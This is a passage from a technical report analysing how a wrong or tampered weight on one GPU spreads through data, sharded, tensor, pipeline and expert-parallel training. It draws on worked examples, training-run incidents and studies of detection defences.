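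In the third case, the error is large enough to destabilise the run. With a single owner, the average gradient includes all of h·δ instead of h·δ/D. If this one weight raises the gradient norm to 20 and the clipping threshold is 1, clipping divides every gradient in the model by 20. An even larger error can push the network into a region where the gradient no longer points back towards a good value. If the weight becomes NaN, the all-gather normally makes the loss NaN on every GPU, and one update can then spread NaN to almost every weight. Skipping that update doesn't help, because the owner sends the same NaN at the next step. Replication is no safer, because one replica's NaN gradient also makes the average NaN.

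Low precision can also stop the correction. If a run stores its weights only in BF16, as Chen and Zhu's does, ordinary rounding cancels any update smaller than about 0.002 to a weight near 0.8.

### Does full sharding make the checksum impossible?

In a footnote, Elsen and colleagues say that ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP's full sharding makes their checksum comparison impossible, because the state is no longer duplicated. They conclude that an error in the update can no longer be detected.

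The first part of the footnote is right, but it already applies at stage 1, where the run has only one copy of each master weight and its Adam averages. The GPUs could still compare their working copies, but all copies of a given weight come from the same owner. If GPU 2 calculates 0.8 instead of 0.3 for a weight it owns, the all-gather sends 0.8 to every GPU and the checksums match. Comparing working copies at stage 1 or 2 can therefore detect a failed all-gather or a damaged copy, but not a wrong update.

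Some such errors can be detected under full sharding by calculating each update twice, which takes little arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, and a step in Chen and Zhu's run covers 65,536 tokens, so each step takes about 390,000 operations per weight, compared with perhaps 15 for an Adam update. If the owner repeats the update itself, it can catch an intermittent error but may make a consistent one twice. Repetition does not help if the owner is compromised, because the owner also reports the result. A second GPU could do the calculation independently, but it would need its own copy of the owner's master weights and Adam averages, which is the duplication that full sharding removes.

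Redundancy can also take up less space than a full copy. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) protects the model's state with parity, extra data from which a system can rebuild lost memory pages. To survive the loss of any 16 pages of 2 MiB within a 2 GiB memory die, the first layer of parity needs only 16 more pages, or 1.6% extra. But Leto is built for pages that the hardware has reported as lost, and it updates the parity together with the weights. A wrongly calculated update would therefore get matching parity, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

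### Hybrid sharding brings back a second copy

In the hybrid sharding (HSDP) that Zhao and colleagues describe, a weight has one owner in each group of GPUs. The run averages gradients across all groups but sends weights only within each group.

In Chen and Zhu's run, each server of four GPUs is a group. Suppose the owner in the first server holds 0.8 for a weight instead of the correct 0.3. The next all-gather gives 0.8 to all four GPUs in that server, while the other 12 GPUs continue with 0.3. The weight's four owners, one per server, then apply the same averaged gradient, so the first server's copy stays 0.5 above the others. The error spreads within its group, as under full sharding, but the difference between groups persists, as under replication.

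With F GPUs in each group, a fraction F/D of the replicas compute at the wrong value. In the quadratic example, the weights settle at these values:

Healthy groups: w* − δ·F/D

Bad group: w* + δ·(1 − F/D)

The table gives results for D = 64 and δ = 0.64. The last column shows the lasting extra loss, averaged over the replicas, as a fraction of what it would be if every replica had the full error.

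| GPUs per group (F) | Stored copies | Healthy groups settle at | Bad group settles at | Lasting extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (replication) | 64 | 0.01 too low | 0.63 too high | 1.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.08 too low | 0.56 too high | 11% |
| 32 | 2 | 0.32 too low | 0.32 too high | 25% |
| 64 (full sharding) | 1 | – | Correct value | 0% |

Two groups are the worst case, because half the replicas pull in one direction and half in the other. If nobody compares the copies, full sharding would do less lasting harm here than any form of hybrid sharding.

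But with hybrid sharding, the owners of the same shard in different groups can compare checksums, as Adept's machines did. With two groups, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which copy. With four, as in Chen and Zhu's run, a single bad copy can be identified because the other three match. The extra copies fit in GPU memory for a model of moderate size. For the model with 7.5 billion weights on 64 GPUs, four copies would take 7.5 GB per GPU, instead of 1.9 GB for one. Like Adept's checksums, the comparison can't reveal a wrong local gradient.

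An exact comparison also requires healthy copies to match bit for bit. Chen and Zhu report bit-identical parameters on all 16 GPUs after repairing ten communication failures in a row. Those failures broke connections without altering any values, so the test didn't measure whether a comparison would catch corruption. It does suggest that interruptions of this kind need not cause false alarms.

Some hybrid layouts keep only one master copy of each weight. FSDP2 duplicates the master weights and Adam averages in each group, but Megatron-FSDP also has a mode, Hybrid-FSDP, that divides them among the groups to save memory. SS-HSDP can do the same. In one of its examples, four GPUs form two groups of two, and each group stores a working copy of every weight, but there is only one master copy. After each update, an all-gather between the groups copies the new value to both. An error made by the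 master copy's owner therefore reaches both groups, and their checksums still match. Engineers can't infer the number of master copies from the number of groups, so they need to check it for each layout.

### What a sharded checkpoint preserves

Under full sharding, every GPU writes its own shard of the checkpoint. According to PyTorch, FSDP2 can do this without communication between GPUs. No other GPU stores a copy of the shard, so an error in a master weight always goes into the checkpoint.

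Errors in working copies usually stay out of the checkpoint. Megatron-FSDP saves the sharded master weights rather than the working copies, and sets both from the file when it loads a model. A restart therefore removes an error in a working copy or a gathered copy, but brings back an error in a master weight or an Adam average at the size it had when the run saved the checkpoint.

In the quadratic example, a checkpoint written ten steps after the error contains an offset of 0.22, and training continues to shrink the offset after a restart. No training follows the final checkpoint, so if the error occurs five steps before the end, the finished model keeps an offset of 0.38.

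With hybrid sharding, the effect of a restart depends on which copies the run saves. If it saves one copy of each shard and loads that copy into every group, the groups will match after a restart, but they will all have the wrong value if the corrupted group wrote that shard. If each group saves and reloads its own copy, the groups will still differ after the restart, and engineers can still find the difference by comparing the files. Saving every copy takes more storage and time. Chen and Zhu estimate that each of their servers would need about 25.6 seconds to write its 43.6 GB, compared with 220 seconds for a training step.

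If a run restarts on a different number of GPUs, the software redivides the weights among them. A healthy GPU may then own the wrong value, while the GPU that caused the error owns different weights. Replacing the defective GPU prevents new errors but doesn't correct the wrong value, which every GPU receives again at the first all-gather.

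## Tensor and pipeline parallelism: weights that stay put and errors that travel

ZeRO and FSDP send each weight from its owner to the other GPUs at every step. Tensor and pipeline parallelism keep each weight on one GPU in a replica. The other GPUs still receive activations and gradients computed from that weight, so if it is wrong, their inputs are wrong too.

### Two ways to cut a matrix

Nearly all large language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B:

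Y = GeLU(XA)

Z = YB

In Megatron-LM, Shoeybi and colleagues cut A into groups of columns and B into groups of rows. On two GPUs, GPU 0 holds A₁ and B₁, and GPU 1 holds A₂ and B₂:

Column split: Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) on GPU 0, Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂) on GPU 1

Row split: Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

Each column of A produces one entry of Y, called a hidden unit. GPU 0 can therefore compute its own hidden units alone, and they are exactly the ones that its rows of B multiply. The GPUs communicate only in the final all-reduce, which produces Z. Cutting A by rows instead would require an extra exchange before the GeLU, because the GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs.

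The attention block follows the same pattern. Each GPU computes some of the attention heads, and a row-split matrix combines their outputs. Each head separately computes how strongly each word draws on the others. A layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the forward pass, an error from a wrong weight therefore stays on its own GPU for at most one block, or half a layer, before an all-reduce spreads it to the other GPUs.

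### What one wrong weight does to the output

Suppose the input is (2, 3) and the nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged. The columns of A are (0.5, 0.1) on GPU 0 and (0.2, 0.4) on GPU 1, and the rows of B are (1, 2) on GPU 0 and (0.5, −1) on GPU 1. The hidden units are then 2·0.5 + 3·0.1 = 1.3 and 2·0.2 + 3·0.4 = 1.6. The table shows the output without an error and with one weight offset by 0.5.

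| | GPU 0's product | GPU 1's product | Sum that both GPUs receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | (1.3, 2.6) | (0.8, −1.6) | (2.1, 1.0) |
| Column split: GPU 0's 0.5 becomes 1.0 | (2.3, 4.6) | (0.8, −1.6) | (3.1, 3.0) |
| Row split: GPU 1's 0.5 becomes 1.0 | (1.3, 2.6) | (1.6, −1.6) | (2.9, 1.0) |

In general, an error ΔB₂ in GPU 1's rows changes the sum to

Y₁B₁ + Y₂(B₂ + ΔB₂) = Z + Y₂ΔB₂.

The output error is the slice's input times the error in its weights, and the all-reduce delivers it to every GPU in the group. This all-reduce sums the outputs instead of averaging them, so the error is the same size in a group of eight GPUs as in a group of two. An error in one replica's gradient, by contrast, is divided by the number of replicas.

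An error ΔA₁ in GPU 0's columns at first changes only GPU 0's hidden units:

ΔY₁ = GeLU(X(A₁ + ΔA₁)) − GeLU(XA₁)

The row-split multiplication turns this into an output error of ΔY₁B₁. In the table, one wrong weight in A changes both output numbers, while one wrong weight in B changes only one. In a model whose layers pass on 4,096 numbers per token, a wrong weight in A could change all 4,096. The difference doesn't last, because the next block combines all of these numbers.

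GeLU can also hide a column-split error. It maps strongly negative inputs to nearly zero, so an error that changes a hidden unit's input from −8 to −7 has almost no effect on the output. Whether a wrong weight does harm can therefore depend on the text being processed.

Once the error is in the output, it tends to stay there. A transformer block adds its output to its input and passes the sum to the next block, so later blocks add to a sum that already contains the error.

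Ma and colleagues had to stop this spreading to measure how often defective machines get a single block wrong. They compared each GPU's result with a healthy machine's before the GPUs combined their results, then overwrote the wrong values. Twelve of the 15 defective machines made errors in this test. On the worst one, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks' forward pass were wrong, but on ten of the twelve, fewer than one in 50,000 were. These accidental errors came in bursts, separated by long stretches in which a machine made none.

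### The backward pass changes the healthy slices

In the backward pass, both GPUs start with the same gradient of the loss with respect to Z, called G. Each GPU uses it to compute the gradients of its own rows of B, and passes a gradient back to its own hidden units:

Gradient of B₁: Y₁ᵀG, on GPU 0

Gradient of B₂: Y₂ᵀG, on GPU 1

Gradient of Y₁ and Y₂: GB₁ᵀ and GB₂ᵀ

Suppose the correct output in the example is (2.1, 1.0) and the loss is half the squared error. Without the fault, G is zero and no weight changes. With the row-split fault, G is (0.8, 0). The wrong weight on GPU 1 gets a gradient of 1.6·0.8 = 1.28, which pushes it back down. But the correct weight of 1 on GPU 0 gets a gradient of 1.3·0.8 = 1.04, so the optimizer lowers it too.

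The layers before this block receive a wrong gradient for two reasons. G is wrong because the output is wrong, and GPU 1 multiplies G by the wrong weight, so its hidden unit gets a gradient of 0.8 instead of 0.4. A second all-reduce adds both GPUs' contributions to the gradient of X, and every GPU passes the total back. By the end of the step, the error can have changed the gradient of almost every weight in the replica, even though the wrong weight never left GPU 1.

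### Layers that every GPU copies

Tensor parallelism keeps a full copy of the small normalisation layers, called LayerNorm, on every GPU. Shoeybi and colleagues let each GPU update its own copy, and point out that no GPU needs to send the others its updated weights. As with replicated data parallelism, this works only while the copies are identical.

If one GPU's copy of a replicated weight is corrupted, gradient updates don't correct it. Suppose a LayerNorm weight is 1.5 on GPU 1 and 1.0 on GPU 0. GPU 1 feeds its slices an input that is 50% too large, and the all-reduce mixes the result into both GPUs' output. In the backward pass, the all-reduce gives both GPUs the same gradient for the LayerNorm's output. Both therefore compute the same update, and the offset stays at 0.5. Weight decay would shrink the offset slowly, but many runs exempt normalisation weights from weight decay.

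#### BLOOM-176B

Such copies drifted apart in 2022 while BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, was training on 384 A100 GPUs. *Training with Confidence*, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, traces this to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. For layers that tensor parallelism doesn't split, DeepSpeed's optimizer clipped the gradients on only the first GPU, so the other GPUs applied unclipped gradients to their copies of the same LayerNorm weights.

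Clipping shrinks the gradient a lot at some steps and not at all at others. The first GPU's running averages therefore gave less weight to steps with large gradients, and its updates differed from those on the other GPUs. Halving the gradients at every step would hardly have mattered, because Adam cancels a constant factor.

The copies began to differ right at the start, yet neither the loss nor the accuracy looked abnormal. The developers noticed after 10 days, while investigating another error, and needed 9 more days to merge the weights and limit the damage. (Jiang and colleagues' introduction gives a slightly different figure, 12 days to diagnose and resolve the problem.)

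The loss probably looked normal because each GPU's slices had trained together with that GPU's own LayerNorm copy. The problem appears only when someone merges the slices into one file, either to use the finished model or to change the parallel layout, because the merged model has only one LayerNorm copy. If that is the first GPU's copy, the slices from all the other GPUs receive inputs they did not train with. Averaging the copies gives a LayerNorm that none of the slices trained with.

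Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small transformer trained on program code, using two replicas of four tensor-parallel GPUs each. The table shows how much merging raised the loss.

| Training steps | Increase in validation loss | Increase in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.014 (1.1%) | 0.032 (2.7%) |
| 4,000 | 0.033 (3.1%) | 0.047 (4.7%) |

The damage grew with training, as expected if the copies kept drifting. A small model can't show how much worse BLOOM itself would have been, but it confirms that a model can train normally and still lose quality when assembled.

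A software bug gave BLOOM's LayerNorm copies different updates throughout the run, so no copy was the correct one. If a fault or an adversary changes the copy on only one of eight GPUs, comparing the copies identifies the bad one. Nothing compared them during BLOOM's training.

### An embedding shard at ByteDance

Most weights in a tensor-parallel group have no second copy in the replica to compare with. The embedding table, for example, has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the rows are split across the GPUs. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each of eight GPUs would store about 6,300 rows. When a token appears in the text, the GPU that stores its row looks it up, the other GPUs contribute zeros, and an all-reduce gives the row to the whole group. The activations here are the weights themselves, so if the row is corrupted, every GPU in the group briefly holds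 the corrupted values, although only one stores them. A corrupted row has no effect at the model's input until its token appears.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes an incident with such a table in a ByteDance run that trained a vision-language model on a thousand GPUs. The code that computes the embedding table's gradient had a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Only rare combinations of tokens triggered it, and it then changed just a few numbers on one GPU.

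At step 3,080, the loss still exactly matched that of a correct run. That step's backward pass then produced the wrong gradient, and the optimizer wrote the result into the GPU's part of the table. At step 3,081, the forward pass read the damaged rows, and the error spread through the tensor-parallel group and into the later layers. The loss differed from the correct run's by 0.00001 and the gradient norm by 0.0000016. By the time the loss curves visibly separated, most GPUs held wrong values.

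An alert about the gradient norm started the investigation. Experienced engineers then spent five days repeating runs, changing settings and replacing pieces of GPU code without finding the cause. The symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers each time. The engineers concentrated on the forward pass where they saw the symptoms, but the race had happened in the previous step's backward pass. When the bug came back in a later run, around step 1,535, they used OpGuard, a tool that compares two runs operation by operation, and in about 15 minutes traced the bug to code that had been in PyTorch for seven years.

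This was also a software fault, but only the weight update depended on the race condition. If defective hardware or an adversary had put the same wrong numbers into the table, the next forward pass would have read them in the same way. The five days of debugging also illustrate how hard it generally is to trace faults under tensor parallelism. Every GPU in the group receives the same wrong sum, so knowing where an anomaly appears does little to identify the GPU that caused it.

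### Pipeline parallelism: forward as activations, back as gradients

Take a toy model with four pipeline stages, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. The weights are 2, 0.5, 3 and 2, the input is 1, and the correct output is 6, so all four weights are right. An error then changes stage 2's weight from 0.5 to 0.6. With half the squared error as the loss, the next step looks like this:

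| | Correct output | Output with the error | Gradient of the stage's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (weight 2) | 2 | 2 | 4.32 |
| Stage 2 (weight 0.6 instead of 0.5) | 1 | 1.2 | 14.4 |
| Stage 3 (weight 3) | 3 | 3.6 | 2.88 |
| Stage 4 (weight 2) | 6 | 7.2 | 4.32 |

Stage 1's output is still right, but stages 3 and 4 receive activations that are 20% too large, so the final output is wrong. Every gradient would be zero without the error, but the wrong output sends a nonzero gradient back through stages 4, 3 and 2 to stage 1. The error therefore affects the whole pipeline in a single forward and backward pass.

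Not every error goes that far within one step. If the weights are correct and something else goes wrong at stage 2, the reach depends on which number it is:

| What is wrong at stage 2 of 4 | Stages with wrong gradients in that step |
|---|---|
| The weight | All four |
| The activations it sends to stage 3 | All four |
| The gradient it sends back to stage 1 | Stage 1 |
| The gradient of its own weight | Stage 2 |

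A wrong gradient leads to a wrong weight, though, so in every case the error affects all four stages in the next step. If the weight changes mid-step, after some microbatches have passed stage 2, only those that still have to pass through it, forward or backward, use the wrong value.

#### Training repairs the output before the weight

All the gradients in the toy model are positive, so training lowers all four weights, including the three that were correct. The output is right again once the product of the weights is back to 6. With small steps of plain gradient descent, this happens when the weights have fallen to 0.515 in stage 2, 1.976 in stages 1 and 4, and 2.984 in stage 3.

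Adam spreads the correction more evenly because it divides out the size of each gradient, so each of the four weights moves by about 0.059. Stage 2's weight ends up at 0.541, with only 59% of its offset gone, and each of the other three weights now has an offset larger than what remains of stage 2's.

In this toy model, only the product of the weights matters, so training stops correcting them once the product is right. A real network has nonlinear functions between its layers and sees varied text, so its loss depends more on the individual weights. But the loss can still recover well before the weights do. Under tensor parallelism, the correction also spreads across GPUs, as with the two rows of B earlier. Restoring only the corrupted weight to its old value would then leave the others wrong, whereas a checkpoint from before the error restores them all.

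#### Into the other replicas

If only one of eight replicas has the error, averaging divides the gradients in the table by eight, to 0.54, 1.8, 0.36 and 0.54. The optimizer then moves all four weights in all eight replicas, although 31 of the 32 GPUs had the right weight. The activations stay within the one pipeline.

SWARM, a system for training over the internet on unreliable machines, has no fixed pipelines. It sends each result to any available machine that holds the next stage, so a machine with a wrong weight can pass wrong activations to many machines at that stage.

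### The same embedding at both ends of the pipeline

Many language models use the embedding table twice, an arrangement called tied embeddings. At the input, the model looks up each token's row. At the output, it multiplies its final activations by all the rows to get a score for every possible next token. A wrong row then affects the model's output much more often, because the model uses it to compute a score for its token at every position, whether or not the token occurs there. A score that is too high also lowers the predicted probabilities of all the other tokens, since the probabilities must add up to one.

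In a pipeline, the first stage needs the embedding table for the lookup and the last stage needs it for the scores, so each usually stores a copy. After every backward pass, the two stages add up their gradients for the table, and each applies the total to its own copy. They exchange gradients but not weights, so an offset in one copy persists.

A quadratic loss again shows where the copies settle. Let a be the curvature of the loss with respect to the input copy and b the curvature with respect to the output copy, and suppose that both uses have the same best value w*. If the input copy is higher than the output copy by δ, the total gradient is zero at these values:

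Output copy: w* − δ·a/(a + b)

Input copy: w* + δ·b/(a + b)

With δ = 0.6 and b three times as large as a, the output copy ends up 0.15 too low and the input copy 0.45 too high. If the error had been in the output copy, that copy would end up 0.15 too high and the input copy 0.45 too low. Either way, the copy with the larger curvature ends up closer to the best value, so you can't tell from the final values which copy was corrupted.

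Tied embeddings are a rare case in which a single replica contains two copies of a large matrix, so the two stages that hold them can detect a mismatch by comparing checksums. If a checkpoint contains only one of the copies, restarting from it gives both stages that copy, whether or not it is correct, as with replicated weights.

### Studies of tampering in pipelines

Most of the research on deliberate corruption in pipelines concerns models that volunteers train together over the internet, where each stage may belong to a stranger. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to study the problem. Its main argument is that each stage in a single pipeline receives one set of activations from the stage before and has nothing to compare it with, whereas in data parallelism many workers send comparable gradients, so outliers can stand out. An honest stage that gets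 wrong numbers will therefore process them and pass on the result.

They tested this by fine-tuning existing models on six machines. One middle stage tampered with what it sent, either forward or back, at a rate of 0.3 or 0.7. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

| Model | No tampering | Forward, rate 0.3 | Forward, rate 0.7 | Backward, rate 0.3 | Backward, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
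| OPT-350M | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |

At the higher rate, one bad stage out of six usually ruined the model. At the lower rate of 0.3, 7 of the 12 runs across the two models and three datasets ended with a better perplexity than the run without tampering. Lu and colleagues suspect that the untampered models had overfitted, or learned the training text too closely, and that the tampering happened to counteract this. If so, the baseline was poor, and the experiment can't measure small amounts of harm. It does show that large and frequent errors get through a pipeline.

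As a defence, they propose that each stage keep a copy of the previous stage's layers and repeat its calculation. They argue that this catches all tampering, but they offer only a logical proof and didn't test detection separately. They also assume that the first and last stages are honest and that only one stage is malicious. Even under these assumptions, an alarm only narrows the culprit down to two neighbouring stages, and this requires a trusted central server.

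In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) object that repeating the work takes half of the computing resources, so they place trusted machines between the stages instead. These machines keep running averages of the activations and gradients and flag any worker whose values are too far from the averages. They also point out that a small error in an early stage can grow through the nonlinear layers and become noticeable only several stages later, where an honest worker may get the blame. When a trusted machine flags a worker, it therefore signals the trusted machines further along to ignore anomalies in the same microbatch.

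In their main experiment, they trained a model with 600 million weights on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages of eight workers each. A quarter of the workers at every stage were malicious, and a quarter of those were active at any one time. Without tampering, the final validation loss was 3.82. The team tried 24 kinds of tampering, half with activations and half with gradients. Under these attacks, the loss was between 3.89 and 11.76 without the defence and between 3.81 and 3.99 with it. Tampering with activations was as harmful as tampering with gradients, though most earlier research on malicious workers had looked only at gradients.

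The defence missed four of the 24 kinds of tampering completely and caught only 75% to 79% of the malicious workers in three others. In those seven cases, the loss ended 0.07 to 0.17 above normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected tampering as limited, and it is small compared with a loss of 11.76. But it may still matter, because in the fault simulations by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, an increase of about 0.1 put a run thousands of steps behind. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that undetected workers can shift the final model only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold, but their proof covers gradient descent with momentum, a simpler optimizer than the AdamW used in the experiments.

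The method also needs an honest majority at each stage, honest workers in the first and last layers, and a warm-up of about 1,000 steps without tampering. Not every run meets these conditions. The method doesn't cover a worker that sends wrong weight gradients to the other replicas. Both teams measured whether the model still learned to predict text, but neither checked whether it had also acquired some unwanted behaviour, and a normal loss in these experiments doesn't rule that out.

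The question has become more practical since 2024. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes decentralised pipeline training as well established and cites a public run that compressed the activations and gradients sent between stages.

### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model such as A.X K1, a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. The GPUs send each token's activations to its chosen experts, and the results come back for the next layer. For a token with activations x, the output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts,

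output = Σ pᵢ·Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ is what expert i computes and pᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. If expert j has a wrong weight that changes its result by ΔEⱼ(x), the output is off by pⱼ·ΔEⱼ(x) for every token that goes to expert j, and by nothing for the rest.

A corrupted expert directly affects only the tokens routed to it, but attention can spread the error to later tokens. If a layer has 64 experts and the router sends each token to 8 of them, with tokens spread evenly, the corrupted expert affects one token in eight. On average, the first affected token in a sequence is the eighth. In the next attention block, each token can draw on the tokens before it, so every token after the first affected one can pick up some of the error. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, practically all of them are exposed after one more layer, though many may be only slightly wrong. Even small errors in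 the activations can make the next router choose a different expert, which makes the error larger.

In the backward pass, the affected tokens contribute wrong gradients to the attention layers and routers that all tokens share. The corrupted expert gets gradients only from the tokens it processed. The router may also learn to avoid an expert that gives bad results. This reduces the harm, but the expert's weights take longer to recover because it has fewer tokens to learn from. Many training runs push the router towards using all experts equally, which counteracts this avoidance.

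Routing can also fail while the experts are fine. In another case that Zhou and colleagues traced at ByteDance, a hardware fault flipped one bit in the step that sorts tokens by expert, which sent one token to the wrong group of experts. The visible symptom was an error about mismatched array sizes in the backward pass, which seemed unrelated to routing. Finding the cause by hand had taken 14 days. No weight was wrong at the start, so comparing copies of the weights would not have revealed the fault.

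## What one compromised GPU can change in a run that combines these layouts

Large runs combine the layouts, so one GPU usually does several jobs. It multiplies inputs by slices of weight matrices, passes activations to the next pipeline stage, contributes to gradient averages and stores some master weights. A compromised GPU can alter the numbers in any of these jobs.

### Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs

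Meta published unusually detailed figures for Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the degree of each kind of parallelism in three phases of training:

| GPUs | Tensor | Pipeline | Context | Data | Tokens per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 64 | 8,192 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 128 | 8,192 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 |

In the second phase, each replica consists of 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, and each GPU computes with about 3.2 billion of the 405 billion weights. There are also 128 replicas, so 128 GPUs hold working copies of the same 3.2 billion weights. The run splits the master weights and Adam averages among those 128 GPUs, so each one owns about 25 million weights, or 0.006% of the model.

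This share depends only on the total number of GPUs. Since p·t·D = n, splitting the optimizer state over all D replicas leaves each GPU with 1/n of the model on average. When the run grew from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, each GPU's shard shrank from 49 million weights to 25 million.

*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds that the run used ZeRO stage 1 when each replica processed at least twice as many sequences per step as there were pipeline stages, and ZeRO stage 2 otherwise. With 16 pipeline stages, the threshold is 32 sequences. Each replica processed 32 sequences on 8,192 GPUs and 16 on 16,384, so the rule implies a change from ZeRO stage 1 to stage 2. Both ZeRO stages keep a single master copy of each weight.

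One compromised GPU in the second phase could make these changes within a step:

| What it changes | Weights involved | Who receives the error | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master weights that it owns | 25 million | 128 GPUs compute with the wrong weights, and the other 16,256 receive activations or gradients computed from them | None |
| Its other working copies | 3.2 billion | The 128 GPUs of its replica | Other replicas get 1/128 of the gradient error |
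| Activations that it sends | Gradients of up to all 405 billion | The 128 GPUs of its replica | Other replicas get 1/128 of the gradient error |

Meta also interleaved the pipeline, so each GPU holds several groups of layers from different depths instead of one continuous block. A microbatch therefore passes through the same GPU several times in one forward pass, and a compromised GPU can disturb it each time.

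#### Long sequences reduce the dilution

The third phase added context parallelism, which splits each long sequence among 16 GPUs that hold the same weights. Each replica then has 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 GPUs, and there are only eight replicas. In every attention layer, the 16 GPUs use an all-gather to share their keys and values, the numbers through which earlier words affect later ones. If one GPU computes wrong keys, the other 15 use them too.

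Meta's way of dividing the sequence makes this worse. To balance the work, it cuts each sequence into 32 chunks and gives every GPU one early chunk and one late one. Every GPU therefore holds a chunk from the first half, where an error can affect more than half of the sequence unless a document boundary stops it. An error in one GPU's working copy could thus disturb much of one replica's gradient, which makes up an eighth of the average, rather than only the GPU's own share of a 128th.

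The number of weights each GPU owns in this phase depends on the size of the sharding group. If all 128 GPUs with the same weights split the optimizer state, each still owns 25 million weights. If only the eight data-parallel replicas split it, each GPU owns 395 million weights, and every weight has 16 master copies.

### A mixture-of-experts model on 512 GPUs

Newer models are mostly mixtures of experts, and their experts have fewer copies than the rest of the model. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights, trained on 512 GPUs with eight pipeline stages, experts split over groups of eight GPUs, and no tensor parallelism. The run shards its optimizer state, as Llama's did.

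Each expert in A.X K2 has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights. With 256 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold about 676 billion weights, or 98% of the model. Each pipeline stage has 64 GPUs. If the groups of eight are formed within a stage, there are eight working copies of each expert and 64 of each attention weight.

| | Llama 3 405B, second phase | A.X K2, experts | A.X K2, other weights |
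|---|---|---|---|
| Working copies of each weight | 128 | 8 | 64 |
| Weights one GPU computes with | 3.2 billion | 10.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Weights one GPU owns | 25 million | 1.3 billion | 23 million |
| Share of one replica's gradient in the average | 1/128 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

One GPU in this run owns about 0.2% of the model, 32 times the share in Llama's second phase, because the run has fewer GPUs. An error in its gradients for the experts also has a larger effect, because averaging divides it by only eight.

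A compromised GPU here would handle most of the tokens that its group processes. It holds 32 of the 256 experts in each layer, and the router picks eight for every token. If the router picked at random, about two thirds of the tokens would pass through at least one of that GPU's experts in a single layer.

Moonshot AI's trillion-weight *Kimi K2* (2025) has a similar structure. According to *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, one complete set of K2's experts occupies 256 GPUs, in 16 pipeline stages of 16 GPUs each. The technical report for K2's successor, quoted on the page *Kimi K2.5*, describes the same 16-by-16 arrangement with ZeRO stage 1, on any multiple of 32 servers. With eight GPUs per server, the smallest permitted run would have 256 GPUs and therefore only one working copy of each expert, so no other copy would dilute a wrong gradient for that expert's weights. The attention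 weights would still have 16 copies.

Some recent runs keep more than one master copy. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside's training library combines hybrid sharding with expert and pipeline parallelism. It shards the weights and optimizer state within each replica and keeps multiple complete replicas of both.

### The layouts side by side

The table below shows each layout on its own, using 64 GPUs throughout so that the rows are comparable. Nobody would actually run 64-way tensor parallelism. Hybrid sharding uses groups of eight GPUs. "Overwrite" means a change that the next synchronisation doesn't undo.

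| Layout | Share of the weights one GPU can overwrite | Who reads them next | Dilution | Independent copies | What enters the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replication | All, in its own copy | That GPU | Others get 1/64 of the gradient error | 63 | The full offset if this GPU writes the file, otherwise a small shift |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 1/64 | All 64 GPUs, after the next update | None | None of the master weight | The full offset |
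| Full sharding | 1/64 | All 64 GPUs, at the next all-gather | None | None | The full offset |
| Hybrid sharding | 1/8, in its group's copy | The 8 GPUs of its group | Other groups get 1/8 of the gradient error | 7 | The full offset if this group writes the file, otherwise a shift |
| Tensor parallelism | 1/64 | That GPU, but all 64 receive the resulting activations | None | None, except for normalisation layers | The full offset |
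| Pipeline parallelism | About 1/64 | That GPU, but all 64 receive activations or gradients | None | None, except for tied embeddings | The full offset |

The compromised GPU has sole control of a 64th of the model in every row except plain replication and hybrid sharding. With tensor or pipeline parallelism, it loses sole control if the run adds replicas without sharding the optimizer state, because each slice then has D independent copies.

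### Does sharding give one GPU more power?

The table suggests that sharding makes a single compromised GPU more dangerous. The argument goes like this:

1. Replication confines a wrong weight to one copy.
2. The healthy copies outweigh it.
3. Sharding leaves no other copy of the weight.
4. So the owner of a shard can do more than a GPU that holds one replica among many.

Replication confines the corrupted value to one copy, but the gradients computed with it still affect the others. In the earlier example, these gradients left the 63 healthy copies about 0.01 away from the optimum. The corrupted value itself also spreads if the run restarts from the bad copy.

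The healthy copies outweigh the bad one only in that they stay close to the optimum. They don't pull it back, since all copies apply the same update. Blanchard and colleagues also proved that no weighted sum can outweigh an arbitrarily large error. In the quadratic example, an offset 64 times as large would move the healthy copies by 0.64, the size of the original offset. It would also raise the bad copy's own loss about 4,000-fold, making the error much easier to notice.

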